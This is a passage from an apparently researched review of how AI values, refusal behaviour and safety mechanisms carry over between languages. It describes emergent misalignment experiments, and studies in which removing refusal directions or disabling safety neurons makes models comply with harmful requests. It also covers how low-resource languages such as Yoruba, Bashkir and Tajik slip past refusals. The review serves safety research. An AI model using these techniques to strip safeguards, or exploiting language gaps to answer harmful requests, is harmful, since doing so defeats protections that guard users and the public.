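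In mathematics, the language of the question mattered more than the language of the reasoning, mainly because models misread questions in languages such as Swahili. The moral experiments that varied the two independently used Chinese and Japanese, which strong models read well, so misreading probably affected the results less. In Swahili, misreading might affect moral verdicts as much as it affects mathematical answers.

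The language a model reasons in also affects what a test of its values can detect. Many models reason in English whatever the input language, so a test with Chinese questions may measure only the verdicts they reach through English reasoning. If a developer later makes such a model reason in Chinese so that users can check its reasoning, its verdicts may change, and the developer would need to test it again.

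## Do values trained in one language carry over to others?

Values trained in one language often carry over to others, though refusals carry over less predictably than opinions. When researchers tuned models towards the political left or right in English, the models' opinions shifted by about the same amount in German, French, Spanish and Italian. But training a model on harmless data in a single language can make it refuse more often in one language and less often in another.

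### Separating post-training from pretraining

A model may give the same opinion in Hindi and English because the opinion carried over from one language to the other, because its training documents in both languages express that opinion, or because the developer post-trained it in both. Companies rarely publish enough about their training for readers to tell which explanation is correct.

An experiment can isolate the effect of post-training. Researchers tune a copy of a model in one language only, then put the same questions to the copy and the original in another language:

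carry-over to German = German answers of the English-tuned copy − German answers of the original

Both versions went through the same pretraining, including the same German documents, so the difference between them comes from the English tuning.

Researchers can study values absorbed from raw text the same way, by continuing a model's pretraining in one language, as in the experiment with Chinese state media.

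### Political opinions shift together in Western languages

Weeber and colleagues first asked 15 models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting-advice tools, which match voters with parties. To check for consistency, they reworded and negated the statements and reversed the order of the answers, then kept the six models that passed at least half of the checks. Overall, these models leaned left or right to about the same degree in all five languages, although public opinion differs between the countries where people speak them. One exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

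The researchers then tuned two of the six models, Phi3.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B, with direct preference optimization (DPO), a preference-tuning method that makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. The statements came from English-language election manifestos in seven countries, including the United States, Ireland and South Africa. To make a left-leaning copy, they marked agreement as the better answer to left-wing statements and disagreement as the better answer to right-wing ones. Left-wing and right-wing statements were equally common, so a copy could not succeed just by agreeing more often.

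On most of the eight policy issues tested, opinions moved in the intended direction in all five languages. Phi3.5-3B showed no significant differences between languages after tuning. Llama3.1-8B showed one, on the welfare state, after tuning towards the right. The shifts to the right were larger than those to the left because the models leaned left before tuning.

No copy was tuned in German, so there is no transfer ratio to compare with the 0.87 for reasoning gains in German. Tuning also lowered the share of answers that clearly agreed or disagreed, from 98 to 87 per cent in French but only from 99 to 96 per cent in English. The tuned models may have refused more often or answered French questions in English.

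The experiment's main limit is its choice of languages. All five are European and have a great deal of training text, and four are close relatives or neighbours of English. Weeber and colleagues expect languages with less text to follow English at least as closely. Anthropic has suggested that training for consistent values works better in languages with abundant data, which would imply the opposite. This experiment cannot show which is right.

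In an earlier study that Weeber and colleagues cite, researchers trained models in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian and measured how the models' expressed cultural values changed in twelve languages. The choice of training language made little difference, but the changes varied between test languages, with no consistent split between Western and non-Western ones. The uniform shift that Weeber and colleagues found may therefore be specific to political opinions, or to languages as similar as the five they tested.

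### Reward models trained on English preferences

Preference tuning often relies on a reward model, a separate model that scores answers so that people do not have to compare every pair. It learns from pairs in which one answer is already marked better, and its scores translate into a probability:

probability that A is better than B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If a reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, the predicted probability that A is better is about 0.73. The model's preferences have carried over to Korean if it was trained only on English pairs but also ranks Korean answers correctly.

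Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, using 86,000 pairs of English answers. They machine-translated the pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese and trained a separate reward model on each version. They then measured how often each model picked the better answer in pairs from a translated benchmark. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the English-trained model was than the one trained in the test language, when both were based on Llama-3.2-3B.

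| Test language | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +7.2 | +2.0 | +1.3 | +6.9 | +4.3 |
| Italian | +7.6 | +6.8 | +0.2 | +9.4 | +6.0 |
| Korean | +0.2 | +0.6 | +3.4 | +12.9 | +4.3 |
| Chinese | −14.0 | +4.1 | +1.4 | +26.7 | +4.6 |

English training gave the better average in every language, and with reward models based on Qwen2.5-3B it was again better, by 2.6 to 4.3 points. We can estimate a rough transfer ratio by assuming that an untrained reward model would guess and be right half the time. On the safety pairs, the ratios for the Llama-based models are between 1.01 and 1.11. On ordinary chat in Chinese, the English-trained model was right only 54.7 per cent of the time, compared with 68.7 per cent for the Chinese-trained one, which gives a ratio of 0.25.

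Some of English's advantage probably comes from better data, since the English reward model was trained on the original text and the others on machine translations. English led by the most on the reasoning pairs, which include mathematics and programming that translation can easily garble.

Hong and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that training in English disturbs a model's existing representations less than training in other languages does. They compared the last-layer activations for the same passages in five languages. Training on English pairs left the differences between languages closest to those in the original model, while training on Korean pairs made the activations most alike across languages. Good transfer may therefore require a model to keep some language-specific information as well as a shared space.

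The English reward model was also useful for tuning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst, and the researchers used these pairs for DPO. Tuning with the English reward model improved the answers in all four languages, as judged by another model, with a gain of 9.3 points in Spanish. It worked at least as well as tuning with a reward model trained in the language itself.

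*CroCo* (2026) also reports gains in most languages from an English-only reward model, and suggests why. DPO needs the reward model to rank answers correctly within each language, but the scores do not have to be comparable between languages. If a reward model scores every Korean answer three points too low, the ranking of the Korean answers stays the same.

Korean speakers might not choose these preferences themselves. *CAPO* (2025) warns that methods for transferring preferences from English often carry over biases that may not reflect what people prefer. The benchmark that Hong and colleagues used cannot detect this problem, because they translated it from English along with its correct answers. A reward model that applied American ideas of politeness to Korean would not score any lower for it. This problem matters more for a model's manner than for whether it refuses dangerous requests.

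### Harmful values can spread too

Training can also give a model values that its developer didn't intend. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as code with hidden security flaws, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated, harmless questions.

*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether emergent misalignment spreads between languages. The researchers used Tiny Aya, a family of small multilingual models (Salamanca, Abagyan et al., *Tiny Aya*, 2026). They trained the models on insecure text in English, then tested them in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba.

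Misalignment appeared in all eight languages, but to different degrees. The models seemed to represent misalignment along a single direction shared across the languages. Misalignment was strongest in the languages whose internal representations overlapped most with that direction, as one would expect if the English training had altered a shared representation.

However, overlap may also reflect how well a model knows a language. Studies of emergent misalignment commonly count an answer as misaligned only if it is coherent, so a model that writes poor Yoruba would seem less misaligned in Yoruba, whatever values it had learned.

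*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) helps explain why the effect is so broad. The researchers trained a model to give bad answers on only one subject by adding a penalty during training, but general misalignment fitted the training data better and was less sensitive to small disturbances. If "give harmful answers" is easier for a model to learn than "give harmful medical advice", it may also be easier to learn than "give harmful answers in English".

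### How robust is emergent misalignment?

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question what these experiments measure. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove this misalignment, and the second round of risky advice had little effect.

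The apparent cure depended on the length of the answers. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made them similar in length, risky advice could misalign the model again. This does not mean the original effect wasn't real, but it shows that a superficial property of the data can easily be mistaken for a change in values. The researchers tested only one base model.

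They also ran a standard test of whether the model would comply with harmful requests, and found no strong effect. Emergent misalignment mainly changes how a model answers harmless questions, so its spread to Hausa or Urdu is weak evidence that a model would also stop refusing dangerous requests in those languages.

Harmless training can produce similar scores. *Position* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers trained models on unusual tastes, either aesthetic or scatological, and had another model grade their answers to eight open-ended questions. Of the coherent answers, 5.9 per cent counted as misaligned after the aesthetic training and 4.5 per cent after the scatological. An earlier study had found 4.0 per cent after training on deliberately bad code. A low rate of misaligned answers might therefore result from almost any unusual training, even if the model hasn't learned anything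 like malice.

A single rate may also not show which behaviours changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar rates could behave quite differently, and warns that a loss of capability can look like a change in behaviour on common tests. This is a particular risk in low-resource languages, where a model may give strange answers only because it writes the language badly. A useful control would be to train Tiny Aya on harmless but unusual English text and test it in the same eight languages. If the same pattern appeared, the harmful content of the original data would not be the cause.

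### Harmless training can change what a model refuses

Most people who fine-tune a model want something like better translations or a chatbot for a particular business, not a change in its values. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) examines how such training affects refusal.

Researchers generated 1,000 ordinary questions and answers in English, checked that none concerned safety, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then trained copies of six small models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3 families, each copy in one of the nine languages, and repeated every run three times. Finally, they gave each copy 440 harmful requests in English and in its training language, using translations that native speakers had checked.

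The table shows compliance rates, in per cent, before and after training for the smallest model in each family.

| Model | Training language | English requests | Requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2 → 65.5 | as left |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5 → 38.4 | as left |
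| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2 → 69.8 | as left |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

Unlike political opinions, which shifted evenly, compliance with harmful requests changed differently across models and languages. Hindi training made Llama-3.2-1B comply with more harmful requests in English but fewer in Hindi. It also weakened Gemma-3-1B's refusal of English requests more than English training did. In Qwen3-0.6B, compliance fell after training in every language except Chinese, but the model also answered fewer harmless requests, so it had probably just become worse at answering.

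Weeber and colleagues trained their models towards particular opinions, so each example pushed in a consistent direction. Hawkins and colleagues used data with no safety content, so any change in refusal was a side effect. Deliberate changes may carry over evenly between languages while side effects do not, but opinions and refusal could also carry over differently however the change is made. Nobody has run both kinds of training on the same models.

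Larger models changed less, but testing them only in English could still be misleading. English training hardly affected how often Gemma-3-4B complied with English requests. After Portuguese training, it complied with four times as many Portuguese requests as before. But training in languages other than English generally made it refuse English requests more often, so a developer who tested the Portuguese-trained model only in English could conclude that it had become safer.

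The researchers used an aggressive training setting, which probably exaggerated the changes. With a gentler one, Gemma-3-1B's compliance with English requests still rose from 30.2 per cent to between 36.8 and 44.8, depending on the training language. A smaller test covered models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using only English and Hindi. After training, Llama again complied more in English and the Qwen models complied less.

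Poor translation might explain some of the differences. Reviewers judged 17 per cent of a sample of the Irish training data to be inaccurately translated, compared with at most 2 per cent for any other language, and the models trained on Irish often behaved differently from the rest. But among the other languages, translation accuracy showed no clear relationship with the changes in refusal.

### Did capability change along with safety?

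Across the six models, a change in capability did not predict a change in safety, which suggests that training did not simply improve or damage the models overall. Hawkins and colleagues measured capability with TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge. In Gemma-3-1B, copies with higher scores tended to comply with more harmful requests. In Llama-3.2-1B, compliance rose while scores fell. In three other models, compliance generally fell while scores rose or stayed the same.

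This is a rare comparison of capability and safety within the same models, and it means that a good capability score after training doesn't guarantee safety. It is weaker evidence on whether reasoning and refusal carry over differently, because TinyMMLU tests knowledge more than multi-step reasoning and the comparison used compliance with English requests only. The training data also weren't designed to improve the scores, so the researchers had no gain in skill to track across languages.

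The researchers also looked for the cause inside the models. For each copy, they computed a direction from harmless to harmful requests, much like the refusal directions in other research, and measured how far training had moved it. In five of the six models, training in English moved the direction the furthest but often changed compliance the least. In the Llama models, a small movement went with more compliance, while in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B it went with more refusal.

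That pattern is hard to interpret. It rests on nine training languages per model, one layer, and distances in a two-dimensional summary of the activations. It also appears to conflict with Hong and colleagues' finding that English training disturbs a model least, although they measured how much the languages differed from one another, not how the model separates harmful from harmless requests. At the least, how far a direction moves poorly predicts how a model's behaviour will change.

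### The reported reversal in Japanese

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) claims that a safety measure can help in English and do harm in Japanese. Iatrogenesis is the medical term for harm that a treatment causes. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, saw a parallel with offenders who learn to talk about remorse without changing their behaviour.

The safety measure was an instruction of about 200 tokens, always in English, that told a model to refuse to take part in coercion and to protect vulnerable people. Because the measure was not trained into the model, the experiment shows how a model follows an English instruction while writing in another language, but it cannot show how trained values carry over.

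In the first study, Llama 3.3 70B played ten people in a residential facility where an authority figure introduces sexual coercion, punishes those who resist and finally enforces silence. In different runs, between none and all of the ten characters received the instruction. Fukui scored each conversation with an index of "collective pathology", in which each part is standardised:

index = private thoughts + sexual content − protective content

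Giving the instruction to all ten characters lowered the index in English by 1.84 standard deviations and raised it in Japanese by 0.77. The Japanese result is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 1.92. Each condition had only 15 runs, and Fukui did not preregister a prediction for this study.

Fukui suggests that the instruction produced more protective talk in Japanese, but that this talk was ineffective. About 89 per cent of the protective statements in Japanese were appeals to group harmony, such as urging everyone to support one another, compared with 41 per cent in English. The English characters more often defended a particular person or proposed a change to the rules. However, the share in Japanese was the same without the instruction, so this habit alone cannot explain why the instruction raised the index.

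The index is a weak measure of harm. A program detected private thoughts by looking for text in parentheses or between asterisks, and sexual and protective content by looking for keywords. A character who privately worries about the coercion therefore counts as evidence of pathology. When Fukui extended the experiment to 16 languages, the instruction raised the index in eight and lowered it in the other eight. The difference between the groups came entirely from private thoughts, while sexual and protective content changed by similar amounts in both. At the point in the first study where the story introduces forced intimacy, characters given the instruction refused 74 per cent of the time in Japanese and 37 per cent in English.

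Nor does the pattern fit a simple account based on culture. The largest increases were in Dutch, Italian and French, not in Japanese.

The reversal also did not appear in GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-Next-80B, where the instruction slightly lowered the index in Japanese, though neither change was statistically significant. In English, the instruction lowered the index in all three models, significantly in two. Fukui therefore describes the Japanese reversal as specific to Llama. Even in Llama, it could be a change in how the model writes fiction in Japanese. A test with a Japanese instruction and human readers judging the characters' conduct would better show whether anyone in the story was less safe.

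## Is refusal of harmful requests represented the same way in every language?

A model represents refusal in nearly the same way in every language where it refuses reliably, such as English, German and Thai. In some languages with little training text, such as Bashkir and Twi, harmful requests activate this representation only weakly or not at all. Researchers disagree about whether the model fails to detect the harm in these cases, or detects it but does not refuse.

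### From value concepts to refusal

Researchers can find a direction for any concept the way Aziz and colleagues did for harmfulness, by taking the difference between a model's average activations on texts with the concept and on texts without it. They compare the directions from two languages using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

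In *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) were early to apply this method to values outside English. They studied seven concepts, including fairness, truthfulness and harmfulness, in 16 languages and three families of models. For harmfulness, one example paired a request for a tutorial on making breakfast with a request for a tutorial on making a bomb. They then checked how often each direction scored the right text higher in new pairs, where guessing would succeed half the time. Even the smallest model reached about 65 per cent in Chichewa, which made up 0.00007 per cent of its training text. A larger model from the same family, BLOOMZ-7B1, exceeded 81 per cent in ten of the twelve languages it had trained on.

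The directions were most similar in the middle layers, but the degree of similarity depended on the training data. In BLOOMZ-7B1, the directions for the four languages with the least text (Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa) were unlike those for the other languages, though the directions for Tamil and Telugu, which are related, still resembled each other. In the Llama-2 and Qwen models, using a high-resource language's direction to detect a concept in a low-resource language often worked at least as well as using that language's own direction. The reverse was less common. This is partly because a poor direction is easier to improve on, though Xu and colleagues report that this does not explain the whole pattern.

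A model can tell toxic text from polite text and still write toxic text, so recognising a concept is different from being disposed to act on it. For harmfulness, however, the researchers also showed an effect on behaviour. Shifting the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model along the English harmfulness direction changed how often it refused in eleven other languages. On average, this change was 96 per cent as large as the change from using each language's own direction.

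### Nearly parallel refusal directions

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether refusal is represented the same way across languages. They translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages and computed a refusal direction for each language from 128 prompts of each kind. Before computing the directions, they dropped harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse, so that each direction would reflect refusal and not just harmful subject matter.

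The directions were close to parallel. When the researchers removed the English direction from a model's activations, refusals dropped sharply in the other languages too. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had the same effect. Adding any of the directions they tried brought compliance close to zero in most languages. If each language had its own refusal mechanism, changing the English one should have left the others largely intact.

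Yoruba was the exception. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9 per cent of harmful requests in Yoruba and 1.9 per cent in English. Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma-2-9B cut its compliance to zero in most other languages, but only from about 58 to 28 per cent in Yoruba.

Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts. In English, the two groups formed distinct clusters. In other languages the clusters were closer together, and the harmful prompts that a model answered lay between them. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which uses a prompt's average distance to its own group (a) and to the other group (b):

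silhouette score = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

The average score over all prompts is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German, which fits the explanation. But it was 0.32 in Yoruba, higher than in German, even though the model complied with only 3.5 per cent of harmful requests in German. The researchers suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts formed a compact group, which raises the score even if the groups are close together. If so, the score is a poor guide to which languages are safe.

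### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in that study, so its results could have been peculiar to Yoruba. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiments in three more languages, using only Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests before and after Ivanova added the English refusal direction, and how well it separated harmful from harmless prompts.

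| Language | Compliance rate | After adding the English direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

This model was generally less safe in languages with poorer separation. It behaved much the same in Belarusian as in English. Its Belarusian refusal direction was nearly parallel to the English one, and adding the English direction almost eliminated compliance in Belarusian.

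In Tajik, the same addition cut compliance by more than half. The part of the model that produces refusals therefore works to some extent in Tajik, even though Tajik requests rarely trigger it. But these figures cover only harmful requests. If the addition also made the model refuse harmless Tajik requests, it did not help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Ivanova concludes that directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik prompts do not reliably affect refusal in any language, but the results for Tajik are less clear-cut. Removing the Tajik direction eliminated about 30 per cent of the model's refusals in English and 63 per cent in Belarusian, compared with 1 and 25 per cent for the Bashkir direction. The model refused only about a tenth of harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik, which may have been too few refusals to estimate the directions well.

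Comparing directions at only one layer can also miss a similarity that appears at other layers. At layer 30, which Ivanova used for the main comparison, the Bashkir direction was almost exactly at right angles to the English one. It was most similar to the English direction at around layers 35 to 40, while the Tajik direction was most similar at around layers 20 to 25.

### How much of the English signal remains?

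Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how far harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili move a model along the English refusal direction. They computed a direction for each language and then the share of the English signal that it retained:

share retained = cosine similarity with the English direction × (length of this direction ÷ length of the English one)

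A Hausa direction would retain 50 per cent if it were parallel to the English one but half as long, and nothing if it were equally long but at right angles to it.

In the middle layers of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share was below 10 per cent in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27 per cent. In half of the combinations the share was slightly negative, so harmful prompts moved the activations away from refusal.

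The formula also shows why so little remained. Dividing each share by its cosine similarity gives directions 28 to 60 per cent as long as the English ones. The models therefore responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts in these languages, but mostly in directions unrelated to the English refusal direction. A stronger response would not be enough unless it was also better aligned with the English direction.

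Oppong and colleagues take their results as evidence that models encode the meaning of harmful requests but do not pass it on to the refusal mechanism. They had native speakers correct a literal translation of each harmful prompt and write a second version adapted to local culture. The directions from the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more, which the researchers see as a sign that the models captured the shared meaning.

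That inference is weak because the researchers computed both directions by subtracting the same average for harmless prompts, and the two versions were about the same subjects. The directions could therefore be similar even if a model recognised only the topic. Better evidence is that Mistral, in one answer, complied with a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so it must have understood what the user wanted. But native speakers found that most of the models understood Twi and Amharic poorly. Amharic words break into many tokens, which may distort the activations before the model computes whether to refuse.

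### Detecting harm and writing a refusal

The clearest evidence that a model can detect harm and still fail to refuse comes from a study of Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and major Indian languages. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) paired each harmful prompt with a closely matched harmless one and translated the pairs into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

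In a middle layer, the direction from harmless to harmful prompts had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages. The Indian directions were 59 to 67 per cent as long as the English one and, by Oppong and colleagues' measure, retained roughly 53 to 60 per cent of the English signal. They were not much longer than the African directions, so they differed from those mainly in being nearly parallel to the English one.

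Refusing involved a separate change in the activations, which was almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction and largest in the last layers. Sarvam-30B sends each token through 6 of 128 small sub-networks, called experts, in most of its layers. Of the ten experts most closely associated with harmful prompts in each language, five to seven were the same for English and each Indian language in the middle of the model, but at most two were the same in the last layer. The model therefore seems to use more of the same processing across languages to detect harm than to turn that detection into a refusal, which would be expected if processing becomes more language-specific near the output.

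The shared signal still affects whether the model refuses. When the researchers strengthened the harmfulness direction throughout an answer, the model refused 65 per cent of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, but only 4 per cent of harmless requests. A random change of the same size made it refuse about 13 per cent of the harmful requests, so disruption alone does not explain the effect.

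The model did most of its reasoning in English even when the request was in an Indian language, yet it still refused those requests less reliably than English ones. The experiment examined one model in depth, but the drop in shared experts near the output also appeared in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### Shared safety neurons

A direction combines thousands of numbers, so it doesn't show whether the same individual neurons are involved in each language. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for safety neurons, which strongly affect a model's output on harmful requests but not on ordinary ones. They searched the attention layers, which move information between tokens. They then compared English with Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali in turn. The safety neurons shared by each pair of languages made up less than 0.3 per cent of the neurons.

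Responses tended to be safer in languages that shared more safety neurons with English. But there were only six languages, and the pattern could arise because more training text in a language increases both sharing and safety. Disabling the shared neurons gives better evidence. In Qwen3-8B, this raised the rate of harmful answers in languages other than English from 18.1 to 27.6 per cent on one test, while disabling the same number of random neurons had almost no effect.

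Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety in these languages relies heavily on the neurons they share with English. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shared neurons seem to play a smaller role. Disabling them raised the rate by 6 points, while disabling each language's full set of safety neurons raised the average rate, which included English, by 37 points. Some difference is expected because the full sets are larger, but the neurons that a language does not share with English appear to matter a great deal.

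Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, found a more central role for shared neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. For each of six languages (English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali), they selected the 5,000 neurons that responded most distinctively to unsafe prompts. They call the neurons that appeared in all six sets the safety kernel. It contained roughly 1,000 neurons in Qwen3-8B (0.12 per cent of those examined) and 1,400 in Llama-3.1-8B (0.15 per cent). Six random sets of 5,000 would almost never share even one neuron.

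The table shows the average rate of harmful answers across the six languages when the researchers disabled different groups of neurons.

| Neurons disabled | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4% | 26.5% |
| Random neurons, as many as in the kernel | 17.6% | 24.2% |
| The safety kernel | 69.1% | 71.6% |
| Each language's full set | 76.8% | 76.4% |

The kernel is only about a quarter of the size of the full sets, but it accounts for almost 90 per cent of their effect. It does not depend much on the choice of languages, since leaving out any one of the six made it between 4 and 18 per cent larger.

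The researchers ranked neurons within each language, so the same neurons can matter in every language but respond less strongly in some. To test whether this difference in strength affects refusal, they recorded the kernel's average activity during safe refusals in English and Chinese, then added it while the models answered in other languages. Harmful answers fell from 20.2 to 12.0 per cent in Qwen3-8B and from 36.0 to 30.7 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, so weak activity in the kernel explains only some of them. The six languages do not include any of those where refusal is known to fail most often, such as Yoruba or Tajik.

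### One mechanism with a weaker signal

Most of these results fit a single refusal mechanism that prompts in some languages activate only weakly. Suppose a model refuses when a prompt scores above 6 along the harmfulness direction. In English, harmful prompts score about 10 and harmless ones about 2. In Swahili, the scores are about 5 and 1. The model still separates harmful from harmless prompts in Swahili, but it answers both because neither scores above 6.

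Aziz and colleagues found this pattern in three models and 23 languages. The models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9 per cent in medium-resource ones and 43.9 per cent in low-resource ones. Yet a direction computed from ten high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other languages. In most languages, a random harmful prompt had more than an 85 per cent chance of scoring higher on this direction than a random harmless one. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores, and the researchers had to add more of the direction to make the models refuse them.

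The researchers set a separate threshold for each low-resource language, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in that language. They added the direction to prompts that scored above the threshold and removed it from those below. The refusal rate for harmful requests rose to 67.2 per cent on average, but 12.7 per cent of harmless requests were also refused. These remaining errors suggest that low scores are not the only problem.

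The remaining failures differed between models. In Gemma-2-9B, 94 per cent were harmful prompts that fell below the threshold. In Qwen2.5-7B, 68 per cent were prompts that the method correctly identified as harmful but the model answered even with the direction added. Qwen2.5-7B's failures therefore seem to arise partly after detection, like those of Sarvam-30B.

The results for African languages are harder to reconcile. Aziz and colleagues could separate harmful from harmless Swahili prompts in Qwen2.5, but Oppong and colleagues found that harmful Swahili prompts moved a Qwen2.5 model very slightly away from the English refusal direction. The two studies used different prompts, and a direction pooled from ten languages may capture harmfulness better than one from English alone. Part of the separation could also come from differences in subject or style, because Aziz and colleagues took their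 harmful prompts from safety tests and their harmless ones from a general collection of instructions. The matched pairs that Kompella and Mahajan used largely avoid this problem, so the case for a shared signal is stronger in Indian languages than in African ones.

### Do the models understand the requests?

Measuring activations does not rule out poor comprehension as the cause of a difference between languages. If a model has not learned the Bashkir word for poison, it can't represent a request in Bashkir for a poison recipe as harmful, however well its refusal mechanism works in English.

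A confused answer can make a model look less safe if researchers count every answer that is not a refusal, or safer if they count only the harmful ones. Ivanova's model failed to refuse about 24 per cent of harmful requests in Belarusian, but only 16 per cent led to a successful attack.

Confused responses are also hard to grade. Aziz and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tested Gemma-2-9B on 572 harmful Yoruba prompts, but Aziz and colleagues counted 67 per cent of the responses as refusals and Wang and colleagues counted 43 per cent. Wang and colleagues translated the responses into English and graded them with a safety classifier. Aziz and colleagues graded them with GPT-4o-mini, which they found was more likely to mistake an answer for a refusal than the reverse.

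*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tests comprehension by asking models to summarise the harmful goal of each request in English. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99.2 per cent of requests written in English, but only 10.0 to 48.4 per cent of those in four lower-resource languages. The models gave harmful answers about as often as in English to the lower-resource requests they understood (71.0 against 67.9 per cent), but less often than in English to those they did not (53.7 against 63.8 per cent).

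Poor comprehension tends to make a model's answers to harmful requests less harmful, so it cannot explain why a model gives useful answers to such requests in a language. It could largely explain why models show little sign of separating harmful requests from harmless ones along the English direction in Bashkir, Tajik and Twi. *TukaBench* (2026), a safety test for African languages, supports this explanation. It reports that models gave more off-target answers in African languages than in English even when the prompts were harmless, so their difficulties are not limited to refusal.

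*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that Aya 101 understood Yoruba poorly even though its training explicitly included the language. Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, understood requests well in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin and rarely gave harmful answers in any of them. So a model can be both competent and safe in a low-resource language, but one example is not enough to conclude that understanding the language made it safe.

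To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure comprehension, activations and refusal on the same requests. They could take only the Yoruba requests whose goal a model can state correctly in English and check their scores along the refusal direction. If those requests scored as high as their English versions and the model still answered them, it would be detecting the harm but failing to refuse. If they scored lower, the model would be failing to fully detect the harm even though it could state the goal.

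## Is safety training done mostly in English enough?

Safety training done mostly in English is not enough for every language. It often makes a model refuse harmful requests in other languages too, sometimes as reliably as training in those languages would. But it falls short in some models, particularly in languages with less training text. Adding examples in other languages usually helps, though such remedies can also make a model refuse harmless requests or answer in the wrong language.

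### How matters stand in 2026

Researchers have documented weaker safety in low-resource languages since 2023. In their August 2026 review, Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that the gap persists and describe a cycle that sustains it. Pretraining data contains little text in these languages, so models represent them poorly, which limits what later safety training can achieve. Developers also lack good tests for finding where that training has failed. Most existing tests are translated from English, and very few cover African languages.

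Developers' own results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation), the model gave harmless responses to 94.67 per cent of harmful requests. With the system prompt from Claude.ai, the figure was 99.53 per cent. The model refused none of the harmless requests without the system prompt and 0.34 per cent with it.

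These figures are averages over the seven languages, so the failure rate in one language could be higher. If each language had the same number of requests, the average of 5.33 per cent without a system prompt could mean 5.33 per cent in every language, or 37 per cent in one and none in the others. On Claude.ai, the rate in any one language could be at most about 3.3 per cent. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports only minimal differences between the same seven languages, so a large gap seems unlikely.

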